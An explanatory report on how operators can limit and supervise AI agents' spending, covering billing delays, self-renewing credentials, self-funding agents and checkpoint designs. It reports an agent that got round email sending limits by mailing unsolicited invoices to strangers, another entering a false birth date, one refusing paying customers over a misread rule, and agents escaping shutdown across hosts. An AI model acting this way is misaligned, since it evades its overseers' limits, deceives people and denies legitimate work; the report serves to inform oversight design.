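However, neither operator had a prepaid balance that needed manual top-ups. AWS billed the first operator after the spending, and the second had auto-recharge turned on. At the DN42 bill's average rate of $272 an hour, a $210 balance with no recharge would have lasted about 46 minutes. The two cases are therefore weak evidence against manual top-ups as a way to limit cost, though they show how easily an operator can end up without them.

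### Why the warning comes late

A cloud provider has to measure what a customer used, price it and add it to the account before anyone can see the cost. AWS updates the data in its budgeting service up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. It warns customers that they may pass a spending threshold before it can notify them, and that costs may keep rising afterwards. A delay of half a day hardly matters for a person who rents a server or two a week, but the DN42 agent could have spent about $3,300 in 12 hours.

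Some customers can pay for more frequent spending data. Snowflake, a data-storage company, announced in *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) that customers could shorten the interval between budget updates to one hour, but they pay for the computing time the extra updates use.

The figures can also be wrong. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* reports that a faulty update to AWS's estimating system showed customers enormous bills they didn't owe. An automatic shutdown tied to those estimates might have stopped an agent that was working properly.

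Even when the warning arrives, it may not stop the spending. An AWS budget can send an email when spending crosses a threshold, but it does nothing else unless the customer has also set up an action. AWS gives the example of a rule that stops the account from creating more resources. Such a rule depends on the same delayed information and leaves existing servers running. AWS also has quotas and permission rules that take effect when an agent makes a request. Kelly recommends both, but notes that neither accounts for how much a particular run has already spent, whereas a budget enforced on each run would.

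The Codex operator had thought the $600 limit was a hard cap. The operator concludes in the post that it behaved like a notification, but can't see how OpenAI applies it and doesn't claim that it malfunctioned. Spending could have reached $812 in a month under either an advisory limit or a hard cap with slow metering. The settings page didn't show which kind of limit it was, and the operator now wants providers to label advisory limits as advisory.

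A stored card removes the pause that an empty balance would have caused. The card is charged repeatedly instead, and the cardholder may or may not notice. The DN42 operator noticed the charges. In the Codex case, three payments went through during the incident and the spending continued. The bank will eventually decline a payment, which does work as a hard cap, but it bases that limit on how much the cardholder can repay. The limit could be a hundred times what the retailer would want a price tracker to spend.

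When an agent shares a key with other programs, its spending blends into their normal traffic, so a rise is harder to spot and explain. Cutting off the key also stops those programs, which gives the operator a reason to hesitate. Kelly likewise complains that a spending limit on a shared key can halt every program that uses it when only one is at fault.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that tested a chatbot using its existing access keys. Thieves stole the keys and ran up $14,000 of AWS charges in one day, when the agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. Any alert would have flagged those charges, but it could still have arrived after most of the money had been spent. Because the thieves spent the money deliberately, the case is evidence of how fast charges can build up on a key, not of how agents behave.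 Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports losses of over $100,000 in a day from the same kind of theft.

### Spending rate times detection delay

When nothing caps the spending, the amount at risk depends on two quantities:

- exposure = spending rate × detection delay

The delay runs from the start of the fault until the spending stops. It includes the time before the cost shows up in the billing data, the time before someone reads and understands the figure, and the time it takes to shut everything down.

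With a hard cap, the exposure is at most what remains under the cap, plus whatever the agent can spend before the provider's meter catches up:

- greatest exposure with a hard cap = amount left under the cap + spending rate × metering lag

An agent can spend money very quickly. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An agent that reconciled a financial-services company's accounting ledger repeatedly tried to fix a corrupted record. It made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live business transactions.

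The delay can also last months. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project that used Claude. The project went 860% over budget (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*), and nobody noticed for nearly five months (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*).

The table gives the average hourly rate in each case and what a 12-hour delay would cost at that rate. Twelve hours is the upper end of the typical gap between AWS's budget updates. Real spending comes in bursts, so the averages are rough.

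| Case | Total spending | Period | Average per hour | Cost of a 12-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent, working normally | $30 | 1 day | $1.25 | $15 |
| Retailer's agent, stuck in a loop | $300 | 1 day | $12.50 | $150 |
| Codex session | $453 | 1 day | $19 | $227 |
| DN42 agent, original bill | $6,531 | About 1 day | $272 | $3,266 |
| Amazon's coding project | $1.8 million | Nearly 5 months | $500 | $6,000 |
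| Agency with stolen keys | $14,000 | 1 day | $583 | $7,000 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | Under 1 hour | At least $50,000 | At least $600,000 |

Late billing data explains very little of Amazon's loss. A 12-hour lag would have cost it $6,000, or a third of one percent of the total. The overrun implies a budget of roughly $190,000, which the project would have used up in about its first 16 days at a steady rate. The billing figures were presumably available for the remaining four months or more. A hard cap, an empty balance or a person assigned to check the figures would have helped much more than better metering.

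The opposite is true of the accounting agent. To keep its loss below $210, someone would have had to notice the fault and stop the agent within 15 seconds. Hourly billing updates would have been far too slow. Even with a hard cap, the agent could have overspent by about $4,000 if metering lagged by five minutes.

Most operators are in between, and for them the slowest step is probably the human response. Suppose the retailer's agent can rent servers, and on Friday at 6 p.m. a fault makes it start spending at the DN42 rate. AWS updates its budget data by 6 a.m. on Saturday and sends an alert. The shop manager reads it on Monday at 9 a.m. and shuts the servers down. By then the agent has been overspending for 63 hours, at a total cost of about $17,100. It spent about $3,300 of that before AWS sent the alert and about $13,900 while the alert went unread over the weekend.

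The retailer's prepaid $210 wouldn't have helped in that example, because it covers only model calls. If that credit had run out on Friday night, the agent could no longer have shut down the servers, so an empty balance can make this sort of fault worse.

Exposure in this sense includes only money. The accounting agent's employer also had to deal with disrupted transactions, and the $50,000 doesn't include their cost. Operators sometimes get money back, as the DN42 operator did when AWS wrote off 71% of the bill, but a refund can't restore a deleted record.

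### Credentials that renew themselves

Buying more credit doesn't extend a credential's expiry date, which is an advantage over a balance. Expiry is otherwise a cruder stop, because it doesn't come sooner when the agent spends faster, as an empty balance does. If a fault starts at a random point in the life of a 30-day key, the average wait until expiry is 15 days. The retailer's looping agent would spend $4,500 in that time if nothing else stopped it, whereas a $210 balance would stop it in about 17 hours.

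More importantly, software can renew many credentials without a person having to do anything. A common arrangement uses two tokens. A person signs in once and agrees that the agent may use, say, the retailer's email account. The email service then issues an access token, which might last an hour, and a refresh token, which lasts much longer. Each time the access token expires, the agent's software sends the refresh token to the service and receives a new access token. The access token can expire 24 times a day without the person having to approve anything again.

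Refresh tokens can expire too, but often not in a way that helps with supervision. Some services cancel a refresh token only after a long period without use, and some issue a new one at each renewal. Under either rule, an agent that works every day keeps its access indefinitely. If a developer changed jobs and left an agent running, its prepaid credit would soon run out, but its refresh token would keep working as long as the agent kept using it.

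Large cloud platforms increasingly replace stored keys with short-lived tokens that software renews automatically. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a design called CB4A that extends this method to AI agents. The main benefit is protection against theft, since static keys like those the three-person agency lost keep working until someone cancels them.

Short-lived tokens also help an operator who has already decided to stop an agent. If the operator blocks renewal, the agent loses access when its current token expires, even at a service that can't cancel tokens early. With one-hour tokens and the DN42 rate of spending, the agent would spend no more than $272 in that time. Automatic renewal can therefore shorten the part of the detection delay between the decision and the stop. It doesn't shorten the time before the decision, because the operator gets no prompt to make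 it.

### The shortening life of web certificates

Website certificates have been through a similar change. A website uses a certificate to prove to a visitor's browser that it controls its address, and the certificate expires after a set time. Certificates could once last 60 months. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members are companies that issue certificates and companies that make browsers, sets the rules. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum from 398 days to 47 in stages between March 2026 and March 2029. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour, as did 25 issuers, and 5 issuers abstained.

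DigiCert, one of the issuers, describes the stages. The last column of the table shows how they affect a company with 100 certificates.

| Date of issue | Longest permitted life | Renewals a year for 100 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 92 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 183 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 365 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 777 |

If replacing a certificate by hand takes 20 minutes, the company's yearly work rises from 31 hours to 259. DigiCert says, plausibly, that a 47-day limit makes automation essential, although DigiCert also benefits when customers need help with certificates. The Forum describes better automation as a side benefit of the change.

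Its main reasons concern how unreliable it is to cancel a certificate. When a certificate is wrong, the issuer has to revoke it and browsers have to find out, and at each step somebody may fail to act or a connection may time out. Expiry doesn't depend on these steps, and the Forum calls the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable". This is good support for the argument that top-ups are useful because they stop an agent by default, since an industry with decades of experience of both methods has decided to rely less on people cancelling certificates and more on letting them expire.

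But the same decision makes manual renewal impractical. An annual renewal gave someone a chance to ask whether the company still needed the website. With nearly eight renewals a year for each certificate, a company will want to automate them, and renewal will no longer prompt anyone to ask that question. An operator who shortened an agent's keys from 30 days to one day, hoping people would check on the agent more often, would probably end up with a renewal script within a week.

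Some people may respond to shorter credential lifetimes by giving up the protection. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate issuer that abstained from the vote, as fearing that websites unable to automate renewal might go back to unencrypted connections. Operators of agents can avoid expiry even more easily, because several providers still let them create a key with no expiry date.

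The precedent is suggestive but incomplete. The 200-day limit has applied for less than nine months, and a person can still handle two renewals a year by hand. DigiCert won't move its customers to 99 days until 1 March 2027. The ballot shows what the industry expects frequent expiry to do, but nobody can yet measure how many companies automated renewal because of it.

Automatic renewal was also less risky for websites than it is for agents. An issuer mainly needs to confirm that the applicant still controls the web address, and software can check that at least as well as a person can. The Forum is even making the check more frequent by reducing how long an issuer may reuse a result, from 398 days to 10. When an agent's token renews, the service similarly confirms that the request comes from the right program, but it doesn't check whether that program spent the past hour sending orders to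 the wrong supplier.

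## What control remains when an agent pays for itself

With auto-recharge and self-renewing tokens, nobody has to act at each renewal, but the money still comes from an account that somebody opened and can close. An agent that runs on its own earnings doesn't need such an account, but it still needs a machine to run on, a model to call and customers to sell to. People disagree about how much control those dependencies leave to anyone who wants to stop it.

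### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight. It obtains and spends enough resources to keep running without a fixed sponsor. It can carry on elsewhere if one party shuts it down, and it adjusts its behaviour as conditions change. They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages:

- **Level 1.** A sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing power and the money, and can stop the agent by ending the program or cancelling its credentials. The retailer's price tracker is at this level.
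- **Level 2.** The agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on a particular host, or on an account tied to somebody's identity, so shutting down that one instance stops it however much money it has.
- **Level 3.** The agent can continue on other hosts when one of them removes it.
- **Level 4.** The agent can also revise its methods and its code when others try to block it.

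Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Most of the practical questions concern Level 2, which an agent reaches when its expected revenue *R* over some period at least matches its operating cost:

- E[*R*] ≥ model calls + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The last two terms, payment fees and failed attempts, are easy to forget. If fees took 3% of the price tracker's sales and failed attempts added 10% to its model bill of about $24 a day, the agent would need 17 subscribers at $2 a day instead of 15.

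The condition also concerns an average. An agent that wins a $900 job about once a month breaks even if it costs $30 a day to run, but without a reserve it will stop the first time a job comes late. Level 2 also requires the agent to control the money it earns. If the subscribers pay into the retailer's bank account and the retailer decides how much to hand back, the agent is still at Level 1, however profitable it is.

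### The five functions at Level 2

Suppose the retailer's agent sells $45 of reports a day, costs $30 to run, and keeps the difference in a wallet it controls.

If the agent pays for itself, it no longer stops when the retailer does nothing. It would stop only after its customers had left and its reserve had run out. With a surplus of $15 a day, each day of profitable trading pays for half a day of running with no customers. After a year of such trading, the agent would hold $5,475, enough for another six months. An agent that nobody wanted any more could run for that long, whereas with a prepaid balance it would have run out of money within a week.

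People also lose a regular reason to review the agent, because its balance no longer runs low. A few other events still prompt a review, such as a tax return, a payment company's identity check or an angry email, but they are infrequent, and the email comes after the harm.

The billing page never showed much, and it shows even less at Level 2 because the balance now mixes income with costs. If the agent's costs tripled to $90 a day while its sales rose to $105, the balance would still grow by $15 a day. A payer could no longer see the rise in costs, which was the one fault the figures could have revealed. The retailer can still read the host's usage records and the agent's logs if it has kept its access, but it no longer has to make payments that would prompt anyone to check them.

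Whoever holds the login for the host can still shut the agent down, even if the agent has its own wallet. But they may be less willing to do so. Declining a top-up saves the retailer $30 a day, whereas stopping a profitable agent gives up $15 a day and annoys more than 20 subscribers.

The prepaid balance limited losses by capping further spending at $210. After a year at Level 2, the agent could spend $5,685, including the original balance, plus whatever it earned after that.

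The retailer is left with a stop button, which works only if somebody notices a problem and presses it. In the earlier example, where someone read the logs one week in five, a faulty agent with a stop button ran for 5 weeks on average. If people read the logs only one week in twenty because they no longer have a payment as a reminder, the average rises to 20 weeks.

### How near a self-funding agent is

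The clearest accounts come from an agent that cost as much to run as the retailer's. Writing as samiopenlife, the agent reports in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* that it had $30 a day for model use and made one sale, a $50 bot it built for a client in its second week. The developer site dev.to banned its account after about 30 days, and Zenn, a Japanese equivalent, suspended another. A job market for agents rejected all its bids. By day 40 it had no working way to earn money.

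The $2,370 figure is $30 multiplied by 79, so the true cost may have been lower. The agent also spent much of its time on unpaid work, including 45 blog articles and a publishing platform for agents, which had two members. The case is a poor test of how much an agent can earn, but it is useful for showing how one can fail to earn money. This agent was able to do the work at least once, but it could hardly ever get anyone to hire it.

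That distinction matters for interpreting the best-known benchmark of paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Qu and colleagues relied on that figure in April 2026 to explain why agents couldn't yet support themselves. The figure is now badly out of date, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

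So agents' ability to do freelance work has improved more than sixteenfold in about a year. But the agents in the index are given their projects, while most of samiopenlife's bids never won one. An agent that satisfies two in five clients may also face refund requests from the other three.

Costs are falling as well. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose samiopenlife kept earning $50 every 79 days while its costs fell at that rate. It would break even after *t* years, where:

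- 2,370 / 13^*t* = 50
- *t* = log(47.4) / log(13) ≈ 1.5 years

This illustration is shaky, mostly because it assumes earnings stay constant. Falling prices help everyone else too. A client who paid $50 for a bot may soon be able to have their own agent build it for a few cents, and then the $50 job is gone. Operators also tend to spend their savings on better models and longer runs instead of keeping them. The 13-fold figure covers model use, while advertising and payment fees have no reason to fall nearly as fast.

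One sale is also very little to extrapolate from. If sales arrive at random, one in 79 days is consistent with a true average of anywhere from one every two weeks to one every eight and a half years. That uncertainty alone puts break-even between ten months and nearly three years away. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, since a better model might win far more work than this one did.

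Tests with real businesses give firmer evidence. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest public models each devised five businesses and ran them for profit, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started on 30 November 2026 with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and was banned from sending unsolicited sales messages.

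| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models, so the actual losses were larger. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it did very little. It interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

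Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses spent about $1,711 to bring in $698, mostly from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. Every sale came through Google's adverts, and 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in about $1,642, roughly $70 short of break-even before the cost of the model. More sales would have raised delivery costs somewhat, and 77 hours in the run-up to Christmas is a short and unusual trading period. Still, the gap is much smaller than the one in samiopenlife's accounts.

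Agents with fewer rules did worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they used about $2,800 of model calls, spent another $360 on purchases, and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. If the agents had paid for their own model calls, the average one would have spent its $300 in about 54 hours.

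Simulated markets are easier for agents than real ones, so profit in a simulation is weak evidence that an agent can find real customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,515 in the bank. Its successor then made no sales to real people.

Agents reported to be profitable tend to have had human help. A podcast credited one agent with $8,000 a month. ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026) explains that the agent's part was to mail 350 postcards, after which a salesperson signed up the clients and a marketing agency did the work. The operator behind *I gave my AI agent $50* reports that the agent earned enough to buy a $750 computer. It took in $3.55 on its first day, and downloads of its product rose sharply on the second, after the operator's Reddit post reached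 more than 200,000 views. In *Agent Economics*, an agent that lives mainly on small donations acknowledges that it isn't self-sustaining and that its operator pays for the model.

The best counterexample is the office shop that Anthropic lets a Claude agent run in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during the project's second phase. That is progress, because in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's vending agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. But the office shop sells to Anthropic's own employees, who walk past it every day, so the agent has never had to find customers, which samiopenlife failed to do.

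None of these cases documents an agent that found its own customers and covered all its costs, including the cost of its model. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, and perhaps only some of the time. But Claude Fable 5.2's two highest-earning lines both lost money, $134 on the building reports and $503 on the funeral programmes, the largest loss of any business in the test. Andon Labs still concludes, according to Faisal, that models are getting close to running a profitable business on their own. Costs are falling and abilities are rising so fast that an honest Level 2 agent could plausibly appear in some niche within a year or two, though any date is a guess.

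### What hosts can see and do

A wallet doesn't protect an agent from its host. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* traces the belief that it does to confusion between two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers use the word for a system that acts on its own perception and learning, while blockchain developers use it for a program that outsiders can't tamper with or shut down. A wallet lets an agent pay for things without waiting for approval, which ordinary banks can also offer through software, but it doesn't provide either kind of autonomy.

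At Level 2, then, the company that rents the agent a server and the company that supplies its model can still stop it, and in practice so can the platforms where it finds customers. It is less certain that these companies would do so.

The platforms banned samiopenlife without any involvement from its operator. The bans ended its income but didn't stop it running, because somebody was still paying $30 a day. A self-financing agent with no reserve would have stopped around day 40. Platforms therefore have more power over an agent that pays for itself than over one with a patron, which is an advantage of self-financing. But the control was crude, because the agent received no explanation for either ban and nothing in its account suggests that it was doing harm.

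Bottleneck Labs' experiment is less comforting. An agent running on the Qwen 3.8 model was selling audits of public software projects by email. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to a second service, which blocked it after another 113 messages. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices directly to customers, and sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to strangers who hadn't ordered anything. In its recorded reasoning, it described the invoices as "a legitimate workaround for delivery." An agent running on Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale.

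The two email companies had each enforced their own rules correctly, but neither could see what the agent did next. Bottleneck Labs could see all of it, and halted the run and voided the invoices once recipients complained. If the operator had been absent, someone would have had to find out which company hosted the machine and persuade it to act against a paying customer because of a few complaints about invoices.

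Identity checks, which vary widely in strength, are another obstacle for an agent without an operator. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* introduces a company run by an AI with $100 and a prepaid card. A person had to set up the accounts on the banking side, which the site calls "things an AI legally can't do". A sign-up form that relies on honest answers is a much weaker check, and it does little to stop the agents that most need checking. Faisal reports that in Andon Labs' test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to.

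### Denton's rules and the cryptocurrency objection

Denton would have the authorities build controls into the payment system itself. He suggests five possible rules:

1. Registration of every wallet that an agent controls.
2. Closer management of the software interfaces through which agents reach financial services.
3. Restrictions on what such a wallet can pay for, or caps on the number and value of its payments.
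4. A system that flags unusual transactions by agents and passes them to someone for review.
5. Powers, prepared in advance, to deny agents service in high-risk situations.

Together, these measures would replace much of what Level 2 takes away. A cap would restore the limit on losses. A flag would prompt someone to look when the agent was behaving oddly, which is a better moment than when its balance runs out. Registration would give the reviewer someone to call. But none of the five would stop the agent if nobody acted, and all of them cover only money. The Qwen agent's invoices sought incoming payments of $49 to $599 each, so a cap on its spending would not have caught them, though a flag on 50 invoices to strangers might have.

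Denton argues that an agent using cryptocurrency to avoid the banks would eventually have to convert it to ordinary money through an exchange, because most hiring and purchasing still happens in ordinary money. Regulators can watch those exchanges. He also expects cryptocurrency to develop bottlenecks, because large networks tend to concentrate around a few firms, such as the exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value). He doesn't claim that this settles the matter, and thinks governing decentralised payments may need new tools.

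Qu and colleagues note that some model services and a few cloud companies already accept cryptocurrency directly. An agent whose customers also paid that way could cover its bills without using an exchange. This is a serious but perhaps not fatal gap in Denton's reply. The cloud company still has to pay for electricity and chips, probably in ordinary money, so a regulator could reach the agent through its suppliers. But the authorities would then be relying on the agent's host again rather than controlling its payments.

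Qu and colleagues think central control "affects prevalence, not existence." Determined developers can spread an agent across companies and countries, so regulation would make such agents rarer without getting rid of them.

This claim is hard to reconcile with their own definition of Level 2, under which a single host can end the agent. It makes more sense for Levels 3 and 4, but even there, by their account, an agent persists only if it re-establishes itself faster than others take it down. Slow, patchy enforcement would reduce the number of such agents, as they predict, but fast enough enforcement would eliminate any particular one.

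They add that something rare can still do harm, citing botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which began on the fringe and had lasting effects. That is a fair warning about software that can multiply, but an agent confined to one host can't. Halving the number of Level 2 agents should therefore roughly halve the harm they do, which would be well worth achieving.

They also suggest "economic frictions" for businesses with no people in them, which could work because an agent has to break even to keep running. The retailer's agent clears $15 a day, so any fee or check that cost it more than that would shut it down once its reserve ran out, without anyone having to find it. But whether an agent survives a fee depends on its profit, not on the harm it does. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent optimising for revenue may discover that illegal work pays better. A fraudulent agent clearing $200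 a day would survive a $20 daily fee that would shut down the retailer's agent.

### Who is liable when no operator can be found

Suppose the retailer has gone out of business and its owner has moved abroad. The agent, now at Level 2, keeps selling price reports and gets some of its prices by breaking into suppliers' computers. The suppliers find out and want compensation.

The law doesn't treat the agent as someone people can sue. Denton lists three ways legal scholars have proposed to assign responsibility. The first treats the agent like an employee and holds its deployer responsible. This is the natural answer when there is a deployer to find, but in this case there is none.

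Product liability would make the developer pay. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed a product liability lawsuit against the developers of a chatbot to proceed after a teenager's suicide. The ruling didn't decide who was at fault. But the longer an agent runs and changes its own methods, the harder it becomes to trace a particular act to something its developer did. The developer of a general-purpose model could also reasonably answer that it had never heard of the price tracker.

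Platform liability would fall on the company hosting the agent, and at Level 2 it looks like the most practical of the three. A Level 2 agent always has a host, which can usually be found and can shut the agent down. Liability would give the host a reason to do that, and to ask who was behind an account before renting out the machine. It would also lead to more bans like the ones samiopenlife ran into, because a company that may have to pay for an agent's misconduct will ban many harmless agents to be safe.

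Qu and colleagues instead consider giving the agent itself a limited legal personality, much as the law does for a company. The suppliers could then sue it, and a court could fine it or order it to stop. It might also have to carry insurance or post a bond. But the researchers recognize that a developer could release a harmful agent, collect the benefits and leave the agent liable. They therefore prefer to attach obligations to the agent's assets, which a court could freeze or seize. People would remain liable if they materially helped to deploy the agent or profited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

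Seizing the assets may be difficult because, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the network. A court would need the wallet's keys, or the cooperation of an exchange or stablecoin issuer that could block the funds. There might also be too little to seize. The agent in this example has $5,685 after a good year, and cleaning up a break-in at several suppliers could easily cost more than that.

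Insurance deals with the shortfall better, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has saved. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that nobody yet clearly assigns, prices or transfers the losses that agents cause, and propose underwriting as a way to do it. Compulsory cover would change which agents could keep running. If an agent does $100 of harm a day on average and the insurer knows it, the premium will be at least $100 a day. The price tracker's $15 surplus wouldn't cover that, so the agent would stop. To break even, it would have to pay for harm that its customers had no reason to consider.

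This needs an insurer that can estimate the harm, which is difficult for agents with almost no claims history. It also needs someone to turn away agents without cover, and the host is again the obvious candidate. Even then, the policy might not cover the suppliers' losses. Insurers generally refuse to pay for deliberate crimes by the people they insure, and it is unclear how they would treat a break-in that no person intended.

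## Checkpoints designed to replace the top-up

Requiring manual top-ups stops an agent by default and caps its spending, but the stops come at arbitrary times and give the payer almost no information. An operator who wants real supervision can build it separately. Five designs look practical today, and the table compares each with the five functions of a checkpoint.

| Design | Stops the agent by default | Prompts a periodic look | Shows relevant information | Involves someone able and willing to refuse | Limits loss in the meantime |
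|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that expires | Yes | Yes, at a chosen interval | Only with a good report | Depends on the reviewer | Only by limiting time |
| Sweep of earnings | Yes, if a person releases the money | At each release | Income and costs only | Weakly, because refusing gives up profit | Yes, for money |
| Budget for each run | Stops the run, not the agent | Only after a halt | Yes, for costs | Yes, after a halt | Yes, for model costs |
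| Spending mandate | Stops purchases only | When the mandate runs out | What the agent may buy | Yes, if the signer reads it | Yes, for purchases |
| Automated review | Holds back single actions only | Irregularly | Yes, for those actions | Yes, because requests are few | Yes, including some fast harm |

No single design does everything, so most operators would need at least two. Tests of run budgets measured cost, and tests of automated review were done on coding. The rest of the case for these designs comes from reasoning about how they work.

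### Permission that expires on a date

The operator records a date, such as 31 January, when the agent's permission to run expires. The software that issues the agent's short-lived access tokens checks this date before each renewal and stops renewing them once it has passed. With one-hour tokens, the agent would lose access within an hour of expiry, even with $5,000 left in its account. Only a person can extend the date, and only after reviewing the agent's conduct.

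This proposal uses ordinary components, and its nearest documented parallel is in shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases by agents. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends that a permission signed in advance expire as soon as the agent could have finished its task. Unlike a shopping trip, price tracking has no end, so the retailer has to choose an interval.

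The interval can now depend on risk, and switching to a cheaper model no longer cuts the number of reviews. Let *h* be the harm a lasting fault does each day, *T* the days between reviews, and *p* the chance that a review catches the fault. If the fault starts at a random time, the first review comes *T*/2 days later on average, and each miss adds another *T* days:

- average harm before someone catches it = *h* × *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2)

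Suppose the agent places a bad order every morning, losing $50 each time, and a weekly review has a 50% chance of catching the fault. The average loss is $525. Reviewing twice as often would cut that to about $263, while doubling the chance of catching the fault would cut it to $175. If spending more time on a review does make it better, the retailer should therefore improve its reviews before adding more of them. The formula also overstates the benefit of frequent reviews because it treats them as independent.

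A 20-minute review by someone whose time costs $40 an hour adds about $13. That is 6% of the agent's running cost if the review is weekly and 1.5% if it is monthly.

The design fails if the reviewer renews without thinking or somebody writes a script to renew automatically. It can also stop a useful agent because the reviewer is on holiday, so the renewal date should fall on a quiet weekday when a deputy is available. It offers no more protection than a top-up against an agent that deletes customer records in a few seconds.

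### Sweeping an agent's earnings

An agent that earns money could still have plenty of cash after its review date, and an operator may want to control that cash too. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide money between a developer and the copies an agent makes of itself. They focus mainly on who profits, so treating these arrangements as supervision is an analogy.

With independent wallets, each copy keeps everything it earns and the developer gets nothing. With a shared wallet, all copies pay into and draw on one pool that the developer set up, and the developer can restrain them by withdrawing the money. With dual wallets, each copy has a private wallet for its running costs. When the private balance passes a threshold, the copy transfers a fraction of the surplus to a second wallet shared with the developer, as a kind of tax.

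The version of the retailer's agent that earns $45 a day and costs $30 to run would save $5,475 in a year with an independent wallet. Suppose it instead had dual wallets with a threshold of $210 and transferred half of anything above that every night. Its private balance would settle at $225, and the retailer would collect $15 a day. If the customers left, the agent would run out of money in about a week, compared with six months for the agent with a year of savings in an independent wallet.

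So the dual wallet restores most of the limit on losses, but not the checkpoint. The tax takes only surplus and always leaves the agent enough to run, so as long as customers pay, nobody has to decide whether it should keep running.

Under a full sweep, the agent keeps none of its revenue. The subscribers' $315 a week goes into the retailer's account, and a person releases $210 to the agent every Monday. Even a profitable agent then has to come back for money, much as Easterbrook thought dividends send managers back to outside funders. But a person learns no more about the agent's conduct from a release than from a top-up. The retailer could fix this by combining the two designs, so that nobody releases money to an agent whose permission has lapsed.

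A shared wallet is a poor substitute because one faulty agent can spend the whole pool, and the operator can't cut off that agent without cutting off the others. Fireblocks recommends a separate wallet and separate access for each agent.

The main weakness of the sweep in the dual-wallet model is that the agent makes the transfer, so the control depends on the agent's cooperation. It is safer to have customers pay directly into an account the agent can't draw on, though the agent could still open another wallet and ask customers to pay there. Refusing a release also costs the retailer $105 a week in profit, which gives it a reason to approve.

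The other drawbacks are small. An agent that finds a bargain on Thursday may have to wait until Monday for the money. Qu and colleagues expect developers to adopt shared and dual wallets early because both pay the developer. If they are right, many operators will already be collecting their agents' earnings and will only need to have a person decide how much to send back to the agents.

### A budget for each run

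A faulty agent can waste a week's money before the next Monday. A run budget covers a shorter period, one job from its first model call to its last.

Microsoft describes a system of this kind called TokenOps. It labels each call with an identifier for its run, including calls by helper agents on other machines. Before each call, a small piece of code around the model compares the run's spending with its budget. At about 80% of the budget, the code switches the run to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, the code shortens the call or halts the run. It refuses all calls from a halted run until an operator resumes the run.

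Microsoft's first version had a bug. A research agent and a summarising agent worked on the same run in separate processes, and each kept its own count of spending. Both counts started at zero, so each agent could spend the full $2 budget, for a total of $4, and still pass every check. The fix was a single shared ledger that both agents' calls update.

A milder form of the problem may remain. To save time, TokenOps by default reads a local copy of the total before a call and updates the shared total just afterwards. Several agents working in parallel could therefore each start a call before the others' costs appear. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which makes each call slightly slower.

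Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials using two existing agent systems. Compared with runs that had no controls, average spending fell 78.9%, from 6.8 cents a run to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within budget rose from 18 of 27 to 26 of 27. This is decent evidence that TokenOps controls cost, although a simple limit on the number of steps might have achieved some of the same saving. Microsoft doesn't report whether the cheaper runs produced equally good answers. It says a cost limit can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and cites research finding that over half of failures in multi-agent systems are problems of specification and verification.

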